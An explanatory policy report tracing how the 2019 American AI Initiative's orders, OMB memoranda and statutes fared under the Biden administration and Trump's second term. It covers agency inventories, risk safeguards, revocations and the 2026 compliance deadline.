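# The American AI Initiative of 2019 and its legacy in US AI policy under Biden and Trump

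## What did the American AI Initiative set up that could outlast it?

The American AI Initiative was the first Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on February 11, 2019, by signing Executive Order (EO) 13859. At least 18 other countries already had a national AI strategy, according to Inside Privacy (2019), a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. The order directed agencies to work on research budgets, data and computing power, regulation, technical standards, the workforce and the protection of American technology from rivals. Before Trump left office in January 2021, the White House added a memorandum on regulating private uses of AI and a second order on the government's own uses. Congress also passed a statute on many of the same subjects.

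Joe Biden then governed for four years. Trump returned in January 2025, issued new orders, and released a new strategy, the AI Action Plan, that July. Whether any part of the 2019 work could survive two changes of president depended first on its legal form.

### Orders, memoranda and statutes

The American Presidency Project defines an executive order as a rule or order that the president issues to the executive branch and that has the force of law. An executive order cannot appropriate money or override a statute, and EO 13859 ends with clauses to that effect. Under another closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so outsiders cannot sue under it when an agency misses a deadline the order set.

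A later president can revoke an executive order with one sentence in another order. By January 2025, presidents had revoked 72 of the 220 orders from Trump's first term, leaving about two-thirds in place. Most orders survive, and later presidents may have neglected them rather than approved of them.

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ranks a step lower. OMB is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and reviews agencies' draft regulations, so agencies have good reason to follow its written instructions. But a new director can replace a predecessor's memorandum. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10, its year-old memorandum on agencies' use of AI, with M-25-21, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

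A statute is much harder to undo, because only another statute, passed by both houses of Congress, can repeal it. A president who dislikes a statute can carry it out slowly or badly but cannot cancel it. Congress can, however, write an expiry date into the law.

### The order of February 2019

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump set out five principles. The United States must:

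- drive technological breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and academia;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment;
- train workers to develop and apply AI;
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values;
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from rivals.

The order turns these principles into six objectives for agencies: sustained research investment, better access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, secure technical standards, training, and a plan to protect the American advantage. Agencies were to reduce barriers while protecting security, civil liberties and privacy, a pairing that recurs throughout the order.

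The order gave the job of coordinating the Initiative to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior officials from the main research agencies. The White House had set up the committee in May 2018, nine months before the order. Its co-chairs decided which agencies had to carry out the Initiative.

| Area | What the order required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Agencies treat AI as a research priority and report planned spending to OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Yearly |
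| Data and computing | Agencies open more federal data and models to outside researchers; six of them give AI priority on high-performance computers | 90 to 180 days for the main steps |
| Regulation | OMB issues a memorandum on regulating AI; regulators then submit plans for following it | 180 days for each step |
| Standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes a plan for federal work on technical standards | 180 days |
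| Workforce | Agencies favor AI in existing fellowship and training programs, with preference for American citizens | Yearly plans |
| Protection from rivals | The national security adviser organizes an action plan, which may be classified | 120 days |

The order contains no spending figure. It told agencies to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", which left the amount to them. Inside Privacy pointed out on the day of signing that the Initiative came with no additional funding. A day later, the American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) observed that the order didn't mention raising total federal research spending, which had been a goal of the Obama administration. The think tank thought the total might be right but the mix of technologies wrong, and it expected the real conflict to come later, when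 agencies asked for resources to meet their new goals.

This description is fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of an executive order because only Congress could have provided some of what was missing. Trump could still have named a target and requested the money.

### From duties to documents

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, completed its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, on August 9, 2019, a day before the deadline. The order required the plan to cover the federal government's priority needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities for American leadership in them. Such technical standards are mostly voluntary agreements among companies and other experts on things like how to measure a system's accuracy or security. The plan therefore guided agencies on where to take part, without regulating anyone.

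The memorandum on regulation took far longer. The order had allowed 180 days, but OMB issued M-21-06 on November 17, 2020, nearly 21 months after the order, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop (2020). In the memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Russell Vought (2020), then OMB's director, told agencies how to approach AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government".

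Vought's test for when to regulate starts from a presumption against new rules. An agency must first identify the problem, such as a market failure, an unclear existing rule or a threat to privacy. It then asks whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private action, already address it. Next, it compares the AI application with what it would replace. If the AI lowers a risk people would otherwise face, the rules should presumably permit it, even if some risk remains. The agency also weighs the costs and benefits of each option and matches the strictness of any rule to the size of the danger. He warned against a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard".

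If a new rule fails this test, the agency may do nothing or use softer tools: guidance for an industry, pilot programs with waivers from existing rules, or voluntary standards and risk-management frameworks. Ten principles accompany the test. Several concern sound rulemaking, including public participation, scientific integrity, flexibility, and the weighing of risks, benefits and costs. Others, including fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure, and safety and security, could also appear in a document from a more interventionist government.

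Vought's memorandum includes a short passage on state law that matters for later policy. He wrote that agencies "may use their authority to address inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stand in the way of a national market. A memorandum cannot give an agency power to displace state law, so "their authority" covers only powers that Congress has already granted. But Vought added that agencies should consider forgoing regulation where a uniform national standard is not essential.

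Vought also addressed the memorandum to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, though only to the extent the law permitted. The American Action Forum had predicted in 2019 that it would leave them out. He gave agencies until May 17, 2021, to submit their plans. By then Biden had been president for four months, so carrying out the memorandum fell to his administration.

M-21-06 did not cover the government's own use of AI. Trump filled that gap on December 3, 2020, with EO 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. Nothing in the 2019 order had called for it, but its text, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), presents it as being in line with EO 13859 and its goals. It contains nine principles for AI in government:

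- **Lawful and respectful of the nation's values**, including privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- **Purposeful and performance-driven**: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks.
- **Accurate, reliable and effective** for the uses for which developers trained the system.
- **Safe, secure and resilient**, including against deliberate manipulation.
- **Understandable** to experts and users, as appropriate.
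- **Responsible and traceable**, with clear human roles and good documentation.
- **Regularly monitored**, with some means of switching off a system that misbehaves.
- **Transparent** to Congress and the public, within legal limits.
- **Accountable**, with safeguards, audits and staff training.

The order's requirement for an AI use case inventory was more durable than its principles, which are easy to sign and then forget. Each agency must list every year the ways it uses AI or plans to. Agencies had to check the listed systems against the order and, within 120 days, make a plan to fix or retire any that fell short. They also had to share their inventories with one another and publish them as far as practicable.

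The order has wide exemptions. It does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems. It also exempts research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map software. Agencies could keep classified and sensitive uses off their lists.

### What Congress put into law

The National AI Initiative Act became law on January 1, 2021, as one division of the annual defense bill, which Congress enacted over Trump's veto. His objections concerned other parts of the bill. The AI text began in the House as H.R. 6216. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, it was meant to formalize coordination through an interagency committee, an office under OSTP and an advisory committee.

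The Act, now chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to establish and carry out a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The 2019 order had agencies report their AI spending to the White House, and the Act added a budget report to Congress that breaks down spending by department. The Act also gave a legal basis to the National AI Research Institutes, which the White House and the National Science Foundation had announced in 2020.

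In January 2021 the White House said five lines of effort from EO 13859 were "now codified into law." These were research investment, computing and data, technical standards, the workforce, and engagement with allies. It also announced that the Select Committee would become permanent and oversee the statutory Initiative.

That list leaves out two of the order's main parts, the guidance on regulation and the plan to protect American technology from rivals. The first omission matters more for what came later, because reluctance to regulate was the most distinctive policy of the 2019 approach. That policy continued to rest on an order and a memorandum, while the less contested work on research and training gained a statute.

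The Act also supplied a better definition of AI. EO 13859 had defined it as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which works as a budget heading but can't be used to decide whether a given piece of software is AI. M-21-06 and EO 13960 instead borrowed a five-part definition from a 2018 defense law. In the Act, Congress wrote a new one, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, it covers a "machine-based system" that works toward objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

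Even the Initiative that the statute created will end on January 1, 2031, under a sunset clause in the U.S. Code, unless Congress extends it.

### Three kinds of evidence for a legacy

Later AI policy often sounds like the policy of 2019, but similar wording is weak evidence that one came from the other. Trump's EO 14179 of January 2025 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The 2019 order, EO 13859, had promised to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI. EO 14179 doesn't mention the earlier order, and the shared wording may have been copied from it or may be a stock phrase.

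An explicit citation is better evidence of influence, because it shows that the drafters knew the earlier document and chose to invoke it. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on the language models that agencies buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), and introduced it as "Building on Executive Order 13960". But a citation can overstate the influence. The 2025 order requires truthfulness, which is close to the 2020 order's principle of accuracy, but it also requires "ideological neutrality", and none of the nine principles in the 2020 order goes by that name.

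The strongest evidence that part of the Initiative lasted is a text that still binds agencies, either because it remains in force or because it was written into statute. The AI use case inventory meets both criteria. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites EO 13960 as a source of the inventory requirement, alongside the 2022 Advancing American AI Act and M-25-21.

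Both of Trump's first-term AI orders appear to stand unrevoked in late 2026. OMB's 2026 guidance directly confirms this for EO 13960. The evidence for EO 13859 is a little older. GAO's review of agencies' AI requirements as of July 2025 included both orders and M-21-06, but not Biden's revoked EO 14110. But much of EO 13859 consisted of tasks with deadlines in 2019, so it can now require mainly recurring work from agencies, such as giving AI priority in research budgets and fellowship programs.

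## What did the Biden administration keep, and what did it change?

Biden left both of Trump's AI orders in force when he took office in January 2021, and his administration inherited their unfinished tasks. Agencies had until May to submit their plans under M-21-06 to OMB, and they had yet to publish their first inventories under EO 13960. The AI in Government Act, passed in December 2020, also gave OMB until the fall of 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and required the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI work.

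### The inherited duties

Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how much of this work agencies had done. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), they counted 45 separate duties in the two orders and the Act. They searched for public evidence that agencies had carried out each one in October and November 2022, and read ambiguous duties in the agencies' favor. They could confirm only about 27 percent. An earlier version of the study, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), gave the share as "less than 40%", which is consistent with the later figure but suggests agencies had done more.

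| Source of the duties | Carried out | Not carried out | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| EO 13960 | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 duties | 27% | 16% | 58% |

The headings for completed and missed duties appear to be swapped in the published paper's table. The table lists the AI in Government Act as 67 percent implemented, but according to the text, agencies met none of the Act's four deadlines.

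The 2019 order has the best record, but some of its confirmed items, such as NIST's standards plan and M-21-06, date from before Biden took office. The large share of unconfirmed items doesn't prove neglect, because agencies may have acted without announcing it. That explanation is less plausible where agencies were required to publish something, as they were for two of the most important duties.

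M-21-06 required agencies to produce regulatory plans for AI. Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and listed four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of the form. The Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety, had posted no plan.

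The figure of 41 agencies was an estimate, because the requirement applied only to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and the researchers could not get anyone to tell them which those were. The reason, according to a December 2023 GAO audit, was that OSTP had designated 14 civilian agencies but never told them, assuming that agencies with a member on the Select Committee would know. Only three of those 14 (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) were among the five that had published plans. The other two, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development, weren't on OSTP's list. The true compliance rate was therefore perhaps one in five rather than one in eight, which is still poor. When GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies the list, OSTP disagreed, and by July 2024 it had reported no progress.

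The other was the AI use case inventory. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that EO 13960 might cover, 168 had no published inventory. Many may have had no AI to list, but 23 of the 49 that an earlier study had found using AI had published nothing either. Even a published inventory could miss important systems. The Department of Homeland Security left out the face recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travelers, even though the system had a public website.

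GAO also had access to inventories that agencies had sent to OMB but not published, so its account is more complete. Twenty of 23 major civilian agencies reported 1,241 current or planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022 and released 888 of them. GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. Nine agencies had included a total of 277 research projects, which the order exempts, and the State Department later removed 15 entries after deciding that they weren't AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to fix these and other problems, and reported that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

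Lawrence and colleagues blame the lack of progress mainly on a shortage of technical staff, weak leadership and vague instructions. They also acknowledge that agencies may take a policy less seriously when a president issues it at the end of a term. That could explain the record of EO 13960, which Trump signed a month after losing the election, but not that of the AI in Government Act, which was a statute and had the largest share of outright failures.

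### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On October 4, 2022, OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Biden administration's first broad statement of how AI should treat people. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, the OSTP officials who announced it, described five protections:

- **Safe and effective systems.**
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination**, with systems designed and used in an equitable way.
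- **Data privacy**, including a say over how others use data about you.
- **Notice and explanation** when an automated system contributes to a decision about you.
- **Human alternatives**: a way to opt out, where appropriate, and a person who can fix problems.

The Blueprint was not binding on companies or agencies, and it acknowledged that some of its protections would need new laws.

Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights continued earlier policy. Perkins Coie's *White House Adopts Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* placed it "on the heels of bipartisan executive orders", which suggests continuity. Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) called it a change from earlier guidance because it started from the harms AI can do.

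The Blueprint cites Trump's second AI order, EO 13960. The White House's *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy* lists it as one of two examples of principles for the ethical use of AI that others had already proposed. The other is the 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. OSTP called the Blueprint "fully consistent with these principles" and with a Biden order on racial equity. It also cited an older precedent, the privacy principles that a federal advisory committee drew up in 1973. The passage does not name EO 13859 or M-21-06.

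This citation shows that the Biden White House regarded EO 13960 as still in effect, since OSTP described it in the present tense as setting principles that govern the government's use of AI. OSTP said the Blueprint was consistent with the order, which does not mean the Blueprint was based on it. The two documents overlap on some points, such as safety, privacy and explanation. But the Blueprint also covered private companies, which EO 13960 did not, and it offered people a human alternative to the automated system, which none of the nine principles of 2020 does. The Blueprint differs even more from M-21-06, because OSTP started from the people affected by AI systems rather than from a presumption against new rules. The Blueprint therefore resembles the 2019 framework on some points and cites part of it once, but was not derived from it.

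The Blueprint had more influence on what followed it. Data & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) credits it with several later actions, including Biden's EO 14091 of February 2023, which told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. The research institute's list mostly shows that these actions came after the Blueprint, not that the Blueprint caused them. Biden's main AI order that October is firmer evidence because it cited the Blueprint by name.

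### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework traces much more directly to the Trump years. Congress ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act, which gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI with companies and other outsiders. NIST released it in January 2023, a few weeks late. The framework divides an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: setting rules and responsibilities (govern), identifying where a system could do harm (map), testing for those harms (measure), and acting on the results (manage).

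The standards plan that NIST wrote in 2019 under EO 13859 already had nine focus areas that, according to GAO, included risk management and trustworthiness. But NIST's duty to write the framework and keep it up to date comes from the statute. The framework is the best example of work from 2019 and 2020 that passed through Congress, was completed under Biden and then no longer depended on any president's order.

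The Biden administration wanted to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for more than advice. In October 2023, Biden told NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. White House officials would then coordinate efforts to make some or all of those guidelines mandatory. This would have made a voluntary framework the basis of binding rules, nearly the opposite of what Vought had in mind when he recommended such frameworks in M-21-06.

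### Executive Order 14110

These instructions came in EO 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which placed more than 100 requirements on agencies. The order kept several parts of the earlier structure. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) adopted the National AI Initiative Act's definition of AI word for word, replacing the older one used in EO 13960. It required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and gave these officers the duties that section 8(c) of EO 13960 had assigned to a "responsible official" for AI. The inventories also continued, but OMB was to update or replace the guidance for them and ask for more information about risk.

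EO 14110 kept EO 13960 in force and amended it, and agencies understood it that way. The Department of Education accepted one of GAO's recommendations on the condition that it referred to EO 13960 "as amended by EO 14110", according to GAO.

EO 13859, by contrast, does not appear in the new order's statement of purpose, its eight principles, its definitions or its rules for AI developers. In section 2(d), Biden named the steps he was building on: the Blueprint, the AI Risk Management Framework and EO 14091. All three date from his presidency. Only the framework had roots in the Trump years, which section 2(d) doesn't mention.

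The largest break with the 2019 approach concerned the companies building the most powerful models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct private industry for national defense, to make them report to the Commerce Department. The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers had to report:

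- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who owned the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do dangerous things.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days.

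Biden's rule was a mild form of regulation, since no company needed permission to train or release a model. But it is hard to fit into the test in M-21-06, which starts from an identified problem, because the rule had companies supply information so that officials could find out whether there was a problem.

Biden built on a Trump order that was not part of the American AI Initiative. Trump signed EO 13984, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud computing, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. The aim resembles the 2019 order's promise to protect American technology from rivals, but the proposal grew out of cybersecurity policy.

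Biden's civil rights and labor provisions had little precedent in the 2019 order. Trump had promised to protect civil liberties and train workers. Biden committed the government to "advancing equity and civil rights" and said AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. He wanted workers to have a say, including through collective bargaining, and opposed uses of AI that worsened jobs or increased surveillance. Both presidents addressed talent, but with different emphases. The 2019 order gave American citizens preference in fellowships, while Biden wanted to attract foreign experts, "not just to study, but to stay".

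The Biden administration carried out its own order faster than the ones it had inherited. In September 2024, GAO reported that all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it had selected for review from EO 14110 were complete by that June, within about eight months of the order. The comparison is somewhat favorable to Biden's order because these tasks fell to the White House and a few central offices rather than dozens of agencies. Still, the officials responsible were now working for the president who had given the instructions, and OMB took only months to write the guidance on AI use that Congress had required by 2021.

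### M-24-10

That guidance was M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024. Both EO 14110 and the AI in Government Act had called for it. By May, GAO had judged that OMB had met most of the Act's requirement, except for a template that agencies were supposed to use for their plans.

M-24-10 set requirements for two kinds of government AI. Rights-impacting AI is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or access to services, such as who gets a benefit. Safety-impacting AI could endanger life, the environment or critical infrastructure. For both, agencies had to assess the likely effects beforehand, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it in use and keep trained people in charge of it. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to check for discrimination, notify people who received an adverse decision and give them a chance to have a human reconsider it.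 Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension.

EO 13960 had already called for monitoring, human responsibility and a way to switch off systems that don't work as intended. M-24-10 added procedures and a deadline for these, along with further protections for rights. Those protections came from the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, which Biden had told OMB to draw on for its minimum practices. Protections that OSTP had published as advice in 2022 therefore became binding on federal agencies, but not on private companies.

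Inventories also became more useful, because agencies now had to identify which of their AI uses affected rights or safety. Publicly reported uses grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies, according to the Brookings Institution (2026). That growth reflects both better reporting and the spread of AI.

M-24-10 covered only the government's own AI, so it did not replace M-21-06. Biden's OMB neither withdrew Vought's memorandum nor made agencies comply with it. In 2024, under pressure from GAO, the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior promised to produce their M-21-06 plans by that December, more than three years late and weeks before Biden left office.

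## What was revoked in January 2025, and what stayed in force?

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through EO 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as printed by Congress, lists EO 14110 59th. Its statement of purpose attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but doesn't mention AI. Trump also revoked EO 14091, which included instructions on algorithmic discrimination. Every item on the list dates from Biden's presidency, so EO 13859 and EO 13960 stayed in force.

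### Why many accounts name the wrong order

Three days later, Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order has no clause revoking EO 14110, although many accounts credit it with the revocation. It refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and its section on next steps is headed "Implementation of Order Revocation."

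The mistake is understandable, because the White House made it too. The purpose section of EO 14179 says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", without naming any. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), says that the new order revokes Biden's. Trump repeated the claim in EO 14365, his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

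The best evidence against all three is a letter of March 17, 2025, in which Trump reported to the Speaker of the House that EO 14110 "was revoked by Executive Order 14148". Biden's order had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks, and Trump was reporting the change under the laws on emergency powers.

### What a revocation leaves behind

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions, but it does not by itself cancel what agencies have already done to carry them out. Agencies act through their own rules, memoranda and contracts, often under powers that Congress gave them. For example, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 (2024), the Biden administration's guidance on the government's use of AI, cites two statutes as its basis, alongside EO 14110. It therefore remained in force for another ten weeks, until OMB replaced it. Just Security, an online journal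 of law and policy, pointed this out soon after the revocation, and added that the Department of Homeland Security still had to publish its AI inventory under Trump's 2020 order and under statute.

Trump ordered two reviews of what remained. In EO 14148, he told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under all 78 revoked actions. In EO 14179, he told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review only AI actions and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions if they could not do so immediately. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18. The advisers had 180 days to write the strategy that became the AI Action Plan.

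The policy in EO 14179 kept the 2019 phrase "sustain and enhance" but replaced "leadership" with "dominance". "Leadership" still appears in the order's title and purpose section, so the change matters less than it seems. The larger difference is that EO 14179 drops the 2019 order's references to civil liberties and privacy and adds a call for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

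The White House linked EO 14179 to Trump's first term only in its fact sheet, which has no legal force. The fact sheet described EO 14179 as building on the 2019 order, the guidance on private AI and the 2020 order on government AI. This shows that the administration wanted credit for its earlier work.

### M-25-21: the same structure on a different basis

Russell Vought, who had written M-21-06 in 2020, was again OMB's director. He signed M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline. OMB released it on April 7, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025).

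OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) rescinded M-24-10 but kept most of its structure. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer. The largest agencies must have a governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, and publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use. Most agencies must still publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Every two years until 2036, agencies must publish a plan for complying with the memorandum or state that they don't use AI.

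The legal basis changed more than the structure did. Biden had created the Chief AI Officer posts in EO 14110, so they needed another legal basis once Trump revoked that order. Vought tied them to EO 13960, from Trump's first term, and EO 14179. He also told agencies to keep their AI trustworthy, secure and accountable "in accordance with Executive Order 13960", and tasked the council of Chief AI Officers with advancing that order's principles.

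M-25-21 does not cover how agencies regulate private companies. A footnote refers agencies to M-21-06 for that. M-21-06, which OMB had issued more than four years earlier, is the main regulatory document that the 2019 order produced, and it contains a presumption against new rules. Vought did not cite the order itself, EO 13859.

Vought merged the Biden administration's two risk categories into one, high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, access to services, health or safety. He listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by police, and hiring for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

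| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EO 14110 and two statutes | EO 13960, EO 14179 and the same two statutes |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Before use | Impact assessment and realistic testing | Impact assessment and testing |
| Discrimination | A separate check for rights-impacting AI | Covered within impact assessments and monitoring |
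| People affected | Notice of an adverse decision and a chance for human reconsideration | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; no separate duty to give notice |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| If a use falls short | Stop it, unless the agency has a waiver or extension | Stop it, unless the agency has a waiver |

Besides the steps in the table, M-25-21 requires staff training, human oversight and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the Chief AI Officer approves them. FedScoop noticed that OMB's list of examples no longer included uses that affect election integrity or imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. These uses could still count as high-impact under the general definition, but agencies don't have to presume that they do.

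The loss of a separate notice requirement may matter more, because people who don't know that an AI system contributed to a decision are less likely to ask for a human review. The new deadline also gave agencies 16 more months to do work that many should already have finished under M-24-10.

OMB issued M-25-22, on buying AI, the same day. It replaced M-24-18 and applied to new contracts from the fall of 2025. Vendors may not use nonpublic government data to train their commercial models without an agency's explicit consent, and agencies should buy American AI where they can. According to GAO, the teams that plan a purchase must also identify risks to the nine principles of EO 13960.

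### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document the required safeguards for each high-impact use or shut it down. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the answers varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work of the agencies whose results the reporters described. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, such as tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed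 the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies avoided the required safeguards by reclassifying some of their AI as no longer high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is not an obvious threat to anyone's rights.

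The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no updates when FedScoop published its findings. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. FedScoop later reported that Homeland Security posted an updated inventory in July 2026.

Agencies now rely mainly on the phrase "principal basis" to keep AI systems out of the high-impact category. In January 2026, Homeland Security decided that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, was not high-impact because it only produced standardized address data, according to FedScoop. In August, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets government hiring policy, used similar reasoning to advise that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more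 AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies the real basis for the decision.

M-25-21 partly supports both sides of this argument. Vought wrote in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for its outcome. But he put hiring and pre-employment screening on the list of presumed high-impact uses, and warned that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably have a large effect on who gets hired. This objection is strongest where officials are busy and tend to accept the recommendation. The personnel office's test depends on the review being independent, which an agency can claim more easily than outsiders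 can check.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes a standards center

The AI Safety Institute also continued after EO 14110 was revoked. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in 2023 to test advanced AI models and develop safety guidance. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

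The center stayed within NIST and was to continue part of its work, making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to evaluate rival countries' AI, check that AI for hidden malicious behavior, and oppose foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies.

In a July opinion piece, Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the name change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Lutnick's statement supports his view that priorities changed, but the testing of dangerous capabilities shows that some safety work continued. Lutnick's emphasis on voluntary standards and American influence abroad also resembles NIST's 2019 standards plan, but his statement cites neither that plan nor EO 13859, so the two can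 only be said to share similar aims.

### Continuity or a change of direction?

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) argues that the two memoranda continued a strategy shared by the last three administrations. In its account, EO 13960 set out principles for trustworthy government AI, Biden's OMB turned them into binding safeguards, and Trump's OMB reinforced those safeguards rather than dismantling them. The White House described the memoranda differently, claiming that they "fundamentally shift perspectives" (quoted in the law firm Taft's *Office of Management and Budget Release AI Procurement and Acquisition*, 2025). In the White House announcement (2025), Lynne Parker, then a senior OSTP official, said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

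Brookings has the better case on the government's own use of AI, because the officers, boards, inventories and most of the safeguards survived. They survived partly because OMB had limited freedom. The AI in Government Act requires it to keep issuing guidance, including on discrimination, and the Advancing American AI Act requires inventories. But GAO traces the Chief AI Officers, the boards and the detailed safeguards for high-impact AI to M-25-21 rather than to a statute, so Vought kept them when he could have dropped them.

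But Brookings was writing in May 2025, almost a year before agencies had to apply the safeguards. Similar rules can protect fewer people if agencies classify few systems as high-impact. The administration kept much of Biden's system for government AI, but this continuity does not extend to private AI. Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting requirements for developers, and Vought sent agencies back to M-21-06, the regulatory policy from Trump's first term.

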